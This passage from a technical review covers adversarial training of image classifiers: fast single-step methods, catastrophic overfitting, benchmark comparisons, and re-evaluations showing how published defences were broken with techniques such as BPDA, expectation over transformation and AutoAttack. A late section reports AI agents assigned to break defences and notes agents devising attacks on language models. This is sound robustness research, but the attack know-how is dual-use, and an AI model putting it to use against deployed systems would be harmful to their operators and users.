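Free training uses full-size FGSM steps, yet its networks withstand PGD, unlike those from earlier plain FGSM training. Wong and colleagues suspected that the starting point made the difference, because free training starts each attack from the previous perturbation while FGSM starts from the unaltered image. They kept FGSM's two passes per batch, one for the attack and one for the weights, but started the attack at a random point in the perturbation set.

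On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, a model trained with FGSM starting from the unaltered image had 0.00% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. Starting from a random perturbation instead raised accuracy to 44.0%, and also lengthening the gradient step to 10/255 raised it to 46.1%.

Wong and colleagues' recipe differs from the failed 2018 attempt by Tramèr and colleagues in its allowed random starting points and its gradient step size. Wong and colleagues tested each change separately on MNIST, over ten random seeds.

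| Random start for each pixel | Gradient step | Accuracy under PGD | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +ε/2 or −ε/2 (the 2018 recipe) | ε/2 | 34.58% | 36.06 |
| +ε/2 or −ε/2 | ε | 26.53% | 32.48 |
| Anywhere from −ε to ε | ε/2 | 72.92% | 10.40 |
| Anywhere from −ε to ε | ε | 86.21% | 0.75 |

The uniform start accounts for most of the gain, and the longer step helps only when combined with it. Wong and colleagues suggested that the 2018 recipe, which leaves each pixel value either unchanged or exactly ε away, may protect the network only at those few values.

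Andriushchenko and Flammarion rejected the idea that a random start helps by supplying training points from the interior of the perturbation set. They ran ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 but moved every pixel change to −ε or +ε before training on the image. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, against 50.48% for the usual version, so training does not need interior points. They argue that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation smaller. With a radius of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, clipping leaves a typical pixel change of about 7/255, and the linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over shorter distances. When they stopped training before any collapse, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did about as well as FGSM with one, at 45.35% against 45.60%.

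However, length alone cannot explain the MNIST table. The 2018 recipe gives a root-mean-square change of 0.71ε, and the recipe in the last row, which worked far better, gives 0.82ε. (Both figures ignore the final clip to valid brightness.) So it is clear which change made the random start work, but less clear why.

The 2020 method was also fast for more than one reason. Wong and colleagues borrowed two techniques from a contest in fast ordinary training: a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run, and half-precision arithmetic. They applied both to three kinds of adversarial training and measured how long each took to reach 45% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, using one Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti.

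| Training method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 10 | 104.94 | 17.49 |
| Free, eight repeats | 80 | 13.08 | 17.44 |
| FGSM from a random start | 15 | 25.36 | 6.34 |

The original seven-step recipe, with a larger network and 205 epochs, would have taken 4,966 minutes on the same card, nearly 800 times as long as the fastest run. The faster attack accounts for only a factor of 2.8, and the network and schedule account for the rest. Each FGSM epoch was 4.1 times faster than a PGD epoch, roughly as expected with two passes instead of eight, but FGSM needed 1.5 times as many epochs. In longer runs, PGD was also more robust, reaching 50.7% robust accuracy after 69 minutes, while FGSM reached 46.1% after 12.

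On ImageNet, training a ResNet-50 with the random start took 12 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti cards. At 2/255, clean accuracy was 60.9% and accuracy under PGD was 43.4%. At 4/255, they were 55.5% and 30.2%. Free training took 52 hours and reached about the same robust accuracy, with clean accuracy three to five points higher. These training times are dated, since the graphics cards are now several generations old.

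Wong and colleagues also checked two small MNIST networks with an exact solver, which determines whether any allowed change to an image alters the predicted label. At a radius of 0.1, 96.8% of the test digits were provably safe after single-step training and 96.7% after 40-step PGD training. Masked gradients therefore did not produce the good scores, at least for these networks.

### How robustness collapses within an epoch

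Single-step training still risks the collapse that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. In one CIFAR-10 example tracked by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23 of plain FGSM training, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

Until then, the loss had risen in nearly a straight line from the photograph towards the edge of the perturbation set, so FGSM landed close to the worst point and PGD never found a loss more than 5% higher. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this straightness as gradient alignment, the cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. It dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. After that, the gradient at the photograph was almost useless for predicting the loss elsewhere in the set.

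FGSM can fail in two ways when the loss surface is curved. It can step in the wrong direction, as it did in the earlier one-pixel example because of a tiny wrinkle in the surface. It can also step in the right direction but overshoot. Suppose the loss is 0 at the photograph, rises to 5 at a shift of 2/255 and falls back to 0 at 8/255. FGSM jumps the full 8/255, where the loss is 0, while an attack that moves 2/255 at a time reaches the peak on its first step.

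Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, saw this second pattern in a real network. After collapsing during training at 8/255, the network kept high accuracy on FGSM images at 6/255 but did much worse at 2/255, even though that change is smaller. They call this epsilon overfitting, where the network becomes accurate at the distance where the training attack always lands but stays vulnerable to smaller changes.

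According to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, the failure reinforces itself because training on images whose loss the attack has lowered distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more such images. Once the attack no longer raises the loss, the network is in effect training on clean data. In a run that Pan checkpointed every 100 batches, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% between two checkpoints while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Finer checkpoints showed that the drop took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. A weak multi-step attack does not reveal the damage either, since accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%.

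The collapse can happen even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, and deleting it raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find a filter like this in deep networks. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes a different explanation, that the training perturbation acts like the trigger of a backdoor attack, a planted pattern that the network responds to instead of the image's content. The two explanations are compatible, because a network that recognizes the perturbation would also have a low loss at exactly the points FGSM reaches.

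### Penalties, warning signals and resets

Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned their measurement into a remedy called GradAlign. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))

Here η is a random change inside the perturbation set. The penalty is zero if the two gradients point the same way, as they do when the loss is linear, and grows as the loss becomes more curved. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign prevented the collapse at every radius tested, up to 32/255. FGSM from a random start worked up to 9/255 but fell to 0% robust accuracy at 10/255, and free training and two-step PGD also collapsed at larger radii. Minimizing the penalty requires differentiating through a backward pass, which made training take about three times as long as with FGSM.

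Teymourian and colleagues get a similar measurement with little extra computation. Single-step training already computes a pixel gradient g at the random start to build the attack. It then runs a backward pass at the attacked image to update the weights, and extending that pass to the pixels gives a second gradient g′, as free training does. PertAlign is the cosine between g and g′. In one FGSM run it began to fall at batch 3775, about 50 batches before accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Gradient alignment began to fall at the same batch, so PertAlign's advantage in that run was that it took less computation.

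Their training method, SORA, uses the same two gradients to set the length of the attack step. Let p be the sign of g, so that p·g, which equals ‖g‖₁, is the slope of the loss along the attack direction at the start. The slope at the attacked image is p·g′, and the ratio of the two is

r = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

On a linear loss, r is 1. If the slope halves over a step of 0.02, r is 0.5. If the slope keeps falling at the same rate, it reaches zero at a distance of 0.04, where the loss peaks. In general, the peak lies at 0.02/(1 − r), and SORA uses this value, capped at 2ε, as the upper limit for its step. It draws each pixel's step at random between zero and that limit, so the attack distance varies. To avoid extra passes, SORA takes r from a running average over earlier batches, assuming the weights change little between batches.

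To counter the collapse, Pan measures PGD accuracy on held-out images after every epoch and, if it has dropped too far, resets the weights to their running average, which many trainers keep alongside the current weights. In Pan's runs, this average kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse. With the reset, none of the CIFAR-10 runs of Pan's base method collapsed, compared with half without it. The reset fails for plain FGSM training, where the average drifts along with the weights.

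### Twenty methods under one protocol

Most of these methods did well in their designers' own tests, which used different networks, schedules and sometimes extra images. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods in one code base. On CIFAR-10, they used each method to train a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs at 8/255, with three random seeds and no extra or synthetic data. From each run, they kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. The table gives the mean ± standard deviation over the three runs.

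| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% ± 0.32 | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 |
| PGD without weight averaging | 85.35% ± 0.14 | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 |
| NuAT | 80.98% ± 0.91 | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 |
| LIET | 80.68% ± 0.51 | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% ± 2.06 | 48.64% ± 0.38 | 1,824 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% ± 1.97 | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 |
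| Free | 75.20% ± 0.43 | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 1,979 |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.66% ± 4.65 | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 |
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% ± 0.95 | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 |
| ELLE | 77.78% ± 8.82 | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 2,943 |

The best fast methods come within half a point of PGD in well under half the time. One of them is LIET, which removes label information from the attack, and its results have the same spread as PGD's. NuAT, which penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, is marginally more robust. Pan's reset method, tested later under the same protocol, reached 50.45%. Pan and Yao helped develop LIET, but they have published the code, so others can check the ranking.

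Averaging the weights raised PGD's robust accuracy by six points and added about 1% to its training time. Every fast method in the benchmark also uses averaging, so comparing them with PGD trained without it would wrongly suggest that single-step attacks beat multi-step ones.

The spreads show that for some methods the mean doesn't represent a typical run. ELLE, which penalizes curvature in the loss, has a mean of 32.46% and a spread of 25.27, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under ten-step PGD, its mean was 50.74% and its spread only 3.46, so the failed run must have scored about as well as the others on the test that Pan and Yao used to choose checkpoints. For FGSM from a random start, a spread of 5.33 would fit two runs near 46% and one near 37%.

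A small spread does not rule out a collapse, though. Plain FGSM has a spread of only 0.30, yet Pan found that it collapsed in all three seeds, between epochs 19 and 21. The benchmark reports a checkpoint saved before the collapse, so the score is low because training effectively ended early. Anyone who uses an unstable method has to train several networks and run AutoAttack on each, which uses up part of the time saved.

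Measured speed-ups are also smaller than pass counts suggest. Cutting the eleven passes of a ten-step attack to two would make training 5.5 times faster, but in the benchmark, FGSM from a random start was 3.7 times faster than PGD, and LIET was 2.7 times faster. Part of the gap is because attack passes take less time than training passes, which lowers the expected speed-up to 4.6 times. Loading images and updating the weights also take the same time for every method, and the more stable methods need extra computation. Pan's, for example, needs three forward passes per update.

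On Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are larger than CIFAR-10's, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds, longer than the 28,573 seconds of the PGD training it is meant to replace. It also scored lower under AutoAttack, at 17.87% against PGD's 19.77%. LIET scored 19.88% and took 11,463 seconds. Some methods save time by using more memory. FGSM-PGI, for example, starts each attack from stored information about earlier ones, and it needed 18.57 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, four times as much as PGD.

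### Attacking fewer images or training fewer weights

Training can also use fewer passes by keeping the strong attack but applying it to fewer images. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack a quarter of each batch with ten-step PGD and train on the rest unaltered. For the attack, they favour images near the decision boundary, where the correct label's score is close to the highest score among the other labels. On CIFAR-10 this gave 40.25% accuracy under 40-step PGD, compared with 38.02% for attacking every image and 30.23% for attacking a random quarter.

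The method should take about a third as long as the full version, because it averages 3.75 passes per image (2.5 for the attack and 1.25 for training) instead of 11. In practice it took 198.53 minutes instead of 255.62, a saving of 22%, although Ye and colleagues describe the speedup as nearly twofold. GPUs process images in parallel, so attacking 32 images may not take much less time than attacking 128.

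The accuracy figures are also hard to trust. An undefended network kept 11.55% accuracy under the paper's attack, whereas other groups measure 0% at this radius, so the attack was probably weak. The paper reports no AutoAttack results. Its fully attacked baseline is also poor, since a ResNet-18 trained with PGD reached 44.33% under the stronger AutoAttack in Pan and Yao's benchmark. Choosing images near the boundary clearly beat choosing at random, but the evidence that it matches good PGD training is weak.

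In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) train without an attack. Near any given image, a network built from on-off units acts as one linear map. They use the pattern of active units to find the input directions that this map amplifies most, then penalize the network's response along those directions. This takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. On MNIST, the method matched 40-step PGD training for changes of up to 1.2% of the image's Euclidean length but did worse for larger changes. They did not test it on other images.

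In vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, the language model takes most of the computation. *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods, TeCoA and FARE, that harden only the image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers that the language model takes as input. FARE's attack looks for the allowed change to the picture that moves its encoding farthest, and training pulls the altered picture's encoding back towards the original. Since many systems use the same CLIP encoder, a trainer can harden it once and use it in LLaVA, a widely used vision-language model, without running the language model during training. The attack still takes several steps, but each step runs through a much smaller network.

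Encoder-only methods markedly reduce accuracy on clean pictures. Liu and colleagues therefore bring a language model back into training, using one with 450 million weights instead of LLaVA's seven billion. The small model describes both the clean picture and the attacked one. Training changes only the encoder, making the first description more likely and the second less likely. Liu and colleagues then move the encoder to the large model. They report nearly unchanged performance on clean pictures, with training about as efficient as in encoder-only methods.

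### Larger radii, harder images and the cost of tuning

The near-ties with PGD training are at 8/255, and the gap widens at larger radii. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM from a random start reached 22.24% accuracy against PGD attacks even when Andriushchenko and Flammarion stopped it before its collapse, while ten-step PGD training reached 30.65%. In their ImageNet runs at 6/255, FGSM from a random start collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. They did not repeat these runs with other seeds, so chance may explain the reversal.

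Results can also fail to carry over to another dataset at the same radius. In the benchmark, NuAT fell from 50.10% on CIFAR-10 to 14.41% on CIFAR-100, where PGD with weight averaging scored 26.90%. Teymourian and colleagues tested several methods on PathMNIST, a dataset of small medical images with fine textures, using the best settings from earlier work. Under AutoAttack, N-FGSM and AAER, which do well on CIFAR-10, kept 1.90% and 1.89% accuracy. SORA, with the same settings on every dataset, kept 35.54%. Its step limit stayed at its maximum for nearly all of training on CIFAR-10 but changed constantly on PathMNIST, which suggests that the collapse is easy to avoid on CIFAR-10.

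Teymourian and colleagues also searched for better settings for the rival methods, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without much worse results on other datasets. Reported training times rarely include such searches. LIET's run is 2.7 times faster than PGD's, so three trial runs to find the right settings would take longer than training once with PGD.

Most of this evidence comes from networks the size of a ResNet-18 and images much smaller than ImageNet's. The largest adversarial training runs on ImageNet, by Wang and colleagues, relied mainly on one- or two-step attacks, but they used a perturbation limit of 4/255, at which even plain FGSM training had not collapsed.

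## The record of published defences attacked again

All these robust accuracies hold only for the attacks that someone ran. Several groups have retested published defences with stronger attacks to see how much of the reported robustness remains. They keep the defence and its perturbation set and change only the search method, so their results don't measure robustness to new perturbation types.

In such a re-evaluation, robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same, and a larger fall means the first test was weaker. An image counts as robust only if every attack on it has failed. Once an attack succeeds, the altered image will fool the same network every time, so later failures can't make the original image count as robust again. This assumes that the network always gives the same answer to the same image, which is not true of defences with random parts. Suppose one attack fools a network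 on images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another on images 31 to 70. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but running both leaves only 30%.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were presented as robust against attackers who have the weights, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that comes from the defence's design. In single-step training, by contrast, the network learns to mask its gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

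Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, shows how a serious test can go wrong. They wanted to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. The encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of binary digits, one for each level the value may exceed. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves every digit unchanged, so the encoding's slope is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no gradient to follow.

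Buckman and colleagues knew this and built a multi-step attack that worked on the digits. Under that attack, at a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10, a network with the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy. A network that also trained on the attack kept 80%, far more than the 45.8% Mądry and colleagues had reported under twenty-step PGD. But adversarial images computed on an ordinary adversarially trained network and transferred to this one cut its accuracy to 67%. An attacker with the weights could have used the same images, so Buckman and colleagues' attack must have missed many harmful changes.

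Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% and then corrected the attack. They kept the real encoding in the forward pass, but in the backward pass they replaced the digit for each level k/10 with a ramp, max(x − k/10, 0), where x is the brightness. At a brightness of 0.66, the ramps for the six levels below it have slope 1 and the rest have slope 0, so the pixel's gradient is the sum of the network's gradients for the first six digits. This gradient is only approximate, but it is good enough to find adversarial examples over many steps. They call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

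Under the corrected attack, the network with the encoding alone had 0% accuracy, the same as a network with no defence. The network with both the encoding and adversarial training had 30%, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which has no encoding, had 47%. The encoding had made adversarial training less effective, because the network had trained only against the weak attack.

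The table lists the defences that have both a reported and a corrected figure. The radius is 0.031 in the ℓ∞ norm, except for the image transformations, which use an ℓ2 limit, and cascade adversarial training, which uses 0.015.

| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
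| Image transformations, such as rebuilding the picture from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the input towards more typical images | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

The two defences whose claims held up are both forms of adversarial training, although the cascade version had claimed little. That version trains partly on attacks saved from an earlier network. Adding PixelDefend to adversarial training made it no more robust.

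Random resizing and padding required a different change to the attack. The gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next, and the designers had attacked only a small, fixed set of draws, dismissing an attack on all possible draws as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over fresh random draws at every step, a method they call expectation over transformation, and reduced accuracy to zero. The same defence had come second in the 2017 competition, where attackers could not see it.

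Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that should be impossible if an attack is working properly:

- A one-step attack does better than a multi-step one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples where the gradient finds none.
- A much larger radius doesn't raise the success rate.

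Thermometer encoding had failed the second of these checks in the paper that introduced it. Passing all five does not prove that an attack is strong, because a network could mask its gradients in a way they don't detect.

The same two corrections still defeat defences of this kind. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports tests on AI agents that read pictures of online shops, with perturbations large enough to notice. One defence, also among the 2018 image transformations, compressed each picture as a JPEG before the agent read it. Accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the compression and 8.3% against one who knew about it and used BPDA. For added random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

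### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of proposed defences tested with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence, rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Almost all of the original papers had included adaptive tests. The new attacks broke all thirteen defences, and most added no robustness over a baseline model.

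The techniques for breaking these defences already existed in 2020, but people used them poorly. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without changing it to fit their own defence. Others optimized a loss that did not measure whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search could fail.

An attack can fail because of the loss it uses. Suppose an attack tries only to lower the correct label's score, and it can reach two points. At the first, the correct label scores 4 and the best wrong label scores 3. At the second, they score 6 and 7. The attack selects the first point because 4 is less than 6, but only the second fools the network, and running the attack for longer or from more starting points won't help.

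Many of the original papers also claimed that combining their defence with adversarial training was more robust than using either alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used in training had been too weak.

They sent their results to the designers of all thirteen defences. All but one group replied, and those who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

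### AutoAttack and a survey of about fifty models

Custom attacks take expert time, and their quality depends on the expert's skill. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to need no tuning. They traced many inflated robustness scores to two weaknesses of ordinary PGD.

The first is its fixed step size, which often makes the loss level off early, however many steps follow. The second is the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its labels, but it can make the gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids this:

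DLR = −(score of the correct label − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the scores are 9, 6 and 3 and the first label is correct, DLR is −3/6 = −0.5, and multiplying all three scores by 1,000 doesn't change it. DLR is positive only when the network mislabels the image.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy starts with a step of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if the loss has stopped rising well enough, then continues from the best point so far.
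2. Auto-PGD with a version of DLR pushes each image towards nine wrong labels, one at a time.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the label, also trying nine wrong labels.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

Each attack fails badly on some models. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack but 0.00% under the second. On another, the first two attacks reduced accuracy to 2.06% and 0.53%, while FAB left it at 58.13% and Square Attack at 71.43%.

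Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on models from 35 papers. Among 49 models without random parts, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had used 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. The largest drop was on MNIST, from 64.25% to 0.00%. All nine models with random parts also scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

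The table compares adversarial training methods from earlier sections with three of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, PGD training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Rice and colleagues, early stopping | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% |
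| Shafahi and colleagues, free training | 86.11% | 46.19% | 41.47% |
| Wong and colleagues, FGSM from a random start | 83.34% | 46.06% | 43.21% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 52.4% | 18.50% |
| Pang and colleagues, new training loss, first model | 80.89% | 55.0% | 43.48% |
| Pang and colleagues, new training loss, second model | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 84.9% | 52.8% | 26.3% |
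| ME-Net without adversarial training | 87.2% | 40.8% | 18.2% |

The five adversarial training methods lost between three and five points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, though the loss for Mądry and colleagues' network is under two points if measured from their 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The other defences lost between 11 and 34 points. k-Winners-Take-All and the stronger model in each of the other two pairs beat Mądry and colleagues' network on reported figures, but none of them does under AutoAttack. ME-Net with adversarial training has about 18 points less robust accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' network, which used adversarial training alone.

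Claims about adversarial training can be inflated too. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, reports a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that even TRADES masks its gradients at some settings of batch size, learning rate and β.

### RobustBench's rules and the limits of a fixed test

RobustBench is still the most widely used benchmark of robust models, according to Bunzel. It ranks models by AutoAttack, but only those for which AutoAttack is likely to be reliable. Croce and colleagues set three conditions:

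- The network's gradients with respect to the image must not be zero in general, which rules out defences that round the input.
- The network must give the same output every time it sees the same picture.
- The network must not run an optimization of its own while labelling an image, because computing gradients through such a loop is very expensive or impossible.

Designers must also publish a paper and share the trained weights, and the maintainers run the test themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a model without its weights, marked as unverified. The leaderboard shows each model's AutoAttack score beside the lowest accuracy anyone has found with any attack.

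Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these conditions usually only make gradient attacks harder. These conditions also mean that the leaderboard can't settle claims about randomized defences. One popular kind uses a diffusion model to clean each image before classifying it. Talluri's survey cites work by Kassis and colleagues (2025), who found that the robustness of this defence collapsed once they computed the gradients correctly and tried enough random draws.

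AutoAttack can also overstate robustness even when a defence follows the rules, as it did with k-Winners-Take-All. This defence keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the picture changes which outputs are kept, so the network's scores jump and its gradients are useless to an attacker. Square Attack lowered accuracy to 18.50%, more than 10 points below what AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks reached. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

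Designers can also adapt to a fixed public test, which weakens it further. Someone who trains fifty variants of a defence and publishes the one with the best AutoAttack score will select partly for robustness and partly for variants on which AutoAttack happens to fail, even without cheating. The same can happen with attacks. Researchers long tested new attacks on the same few public networks, and Croce and colleagues suspect that some attacks now overfit to them. An attack that gains 0.03 points on Mądry and colleagues' network may do worse than other attacks on other networks.

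Some attacks are stronger than AutoAttack. Talluri reports that one by Guo and colleagues beat it on 16 of 20 defended models. Guo's attack targets networks in which one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest, which misdirects the search for adversarial examples.

### Choosing a combination of attacks by computer

AutoAttack does not show how far its score lies above the lowest accuracy that other attacks could reach. It also uses the same settings however much computing time the tester has. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) introduced a program that builds attack combinations from AutoAttack's own components. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) starts from a broad pool of attacks that, like FAB, look for the smallest harmful change to each image. One run then gives the robust accuracy at every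 radius, because an image counts as robust at radius ε if the smallest harmful change found is larger than ε.

The attack frontier is a curve of robust accuracy against radius. For each image, it uses the smallest change with which any attack in the pool fools the network. Suppose one attack needs a change of 6/255 on a first image and 9/255 on a second, and another attack needs the reverse. At a radius of 8/255, each attack alone fools the network on one image, and together they fool it on both.

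Running the whole pool would take too long, so a simple procedure picks a few attacks:

1. Start with no attacks.
2. Consider every option for adding an attack or giving more steps to one already chosen.
3. Take the option that brings the curve closest to the frontier per extra query, where each forward or backward pass counts as one query.
4. Repeat until the query budget runs out.

Scionis and colleagues tested the combinations on 13 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet defences that they had not used when choosing the combinations. For ℓ2 changes, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 with 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. For ℓ1 changes, they did so on 8 defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. Under ℓ∞, the norm that most papers use, they did so on at most 10, so AutoAttack remained the better test for the other three.

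The frontier is a useful yardstick, but an attack not yet in its pool could go below it. The curves also give reason for caution about rankings, because changing the radius from RobustBench's usual one moved 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places under ℓ2 attacks, and all 10 ImageNet models by at least two places under ℓ∞ attacks.

### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), who include some of the same researchers, tested this with *AutoAdvExBench*. They collected 51 implementations of defences from 46 published papers and added 24 from a Google self-study course, which had rewritten published defences as short, readable exercises. An AI agent received the code, a radius and 1,000 images, and had to return altered images. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on these images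 fell below half of its clean accuracy.

That threshold does not separate useful defences from useless ones. Mądry and colleagues' network would narrowly pass, since its accuracy under AutoAttack is 44.04% and half of 87.14% is 43.57%. The free-trained network of Shafahi and colleagues would count as broken at 41.47%, although it is far more robust than an ordinary network.

In the version of the paper presented at ICML in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues report that their agents together broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real implementations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations, the most of any single model, and 79% of the exercises. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations.

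The difference came largely from the software. The March 2025 version of the paper reports how far Claude Sonnet 3.7, then the best agent, got at each step. It got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form, computed gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and finished a multi-step attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have. The best agent also never found a correction when a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues' work was about finding such corrections.

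Researchers had already published attacks on some of these defences, so the models may have seen those attacks in their training data. This probably helped little, because success rates barely changed when Carlini and colleagues gave an agent the published attack paper.

All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and AI agents have since become much better at long software tasks, so the 37% is probably well below what current agents could do. The nearest newer evidence is on attacks against language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attack algorithms that outperform more than 30 existing ones.

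### Which defences enter the record

These defences were not a random sample, so the share that was broken cannot be taken as the share among all defences. Athalye and colleagues left out two defences with proofs and *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, which claimed only black-box robustness. Better transfer attacks later removed much of that robustness. Tramèr and colleagues chose one defence for each distinct idea, from work that had passed review at a major conference. But they chose all thirteen before attacking them and reported every result, so they did not select for successful attacks.

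The record also depends on which models and code are available. Croce and Hein could test only models they could obtain or retrain, and several designers didn't reply or had no code to share. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitable defences with public code but, after a few hours of work on each, could get the code from only 46 papers to run. Researchers rarely publish an attack that breaks a single defence, since reviewers don't treat it as a contribution, and a failed attack is even harder to publish. The record therefore omits both broken and robust defences, and nobody has measured which kind it omits more often.

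A defence that nobody has broken may have attracted few attackers. The evidence for adversarial training is stronger, because people who invent attacks have used Mądry and colleagues' public networks as a standard target for years. By 2021, the best two attacks on their CIFAR-10 network differed by only 0.03 points. This is good evidence that gradient-based and random searches would find few further errors on that network, though only a proof can rule out a better attack. The most robust MNIST model in Croce and Hein's survey kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its designers had proved a lower bound of 93.32%, so no future attack within that perturbation set can lower its accuracy by more than another 0.64 points.

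## Tests with kinds of perturbation left out of training

A small test in the appendix of Tramèr and colleagues' 2018 paper changed the kind of perturbation, whereas the re-evaluations of published defences changed only the search method. They rotated MNIST digits by 20° and then ran a multi-step ℓ∞ attack on the rotated images. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD labelled only 65% of these images correctly. When Tramèr and colleagues also flipped five random pixels in each image, accuracy fell below 50%. Without an attack, the network's error on rotated digits stayed below 5%.

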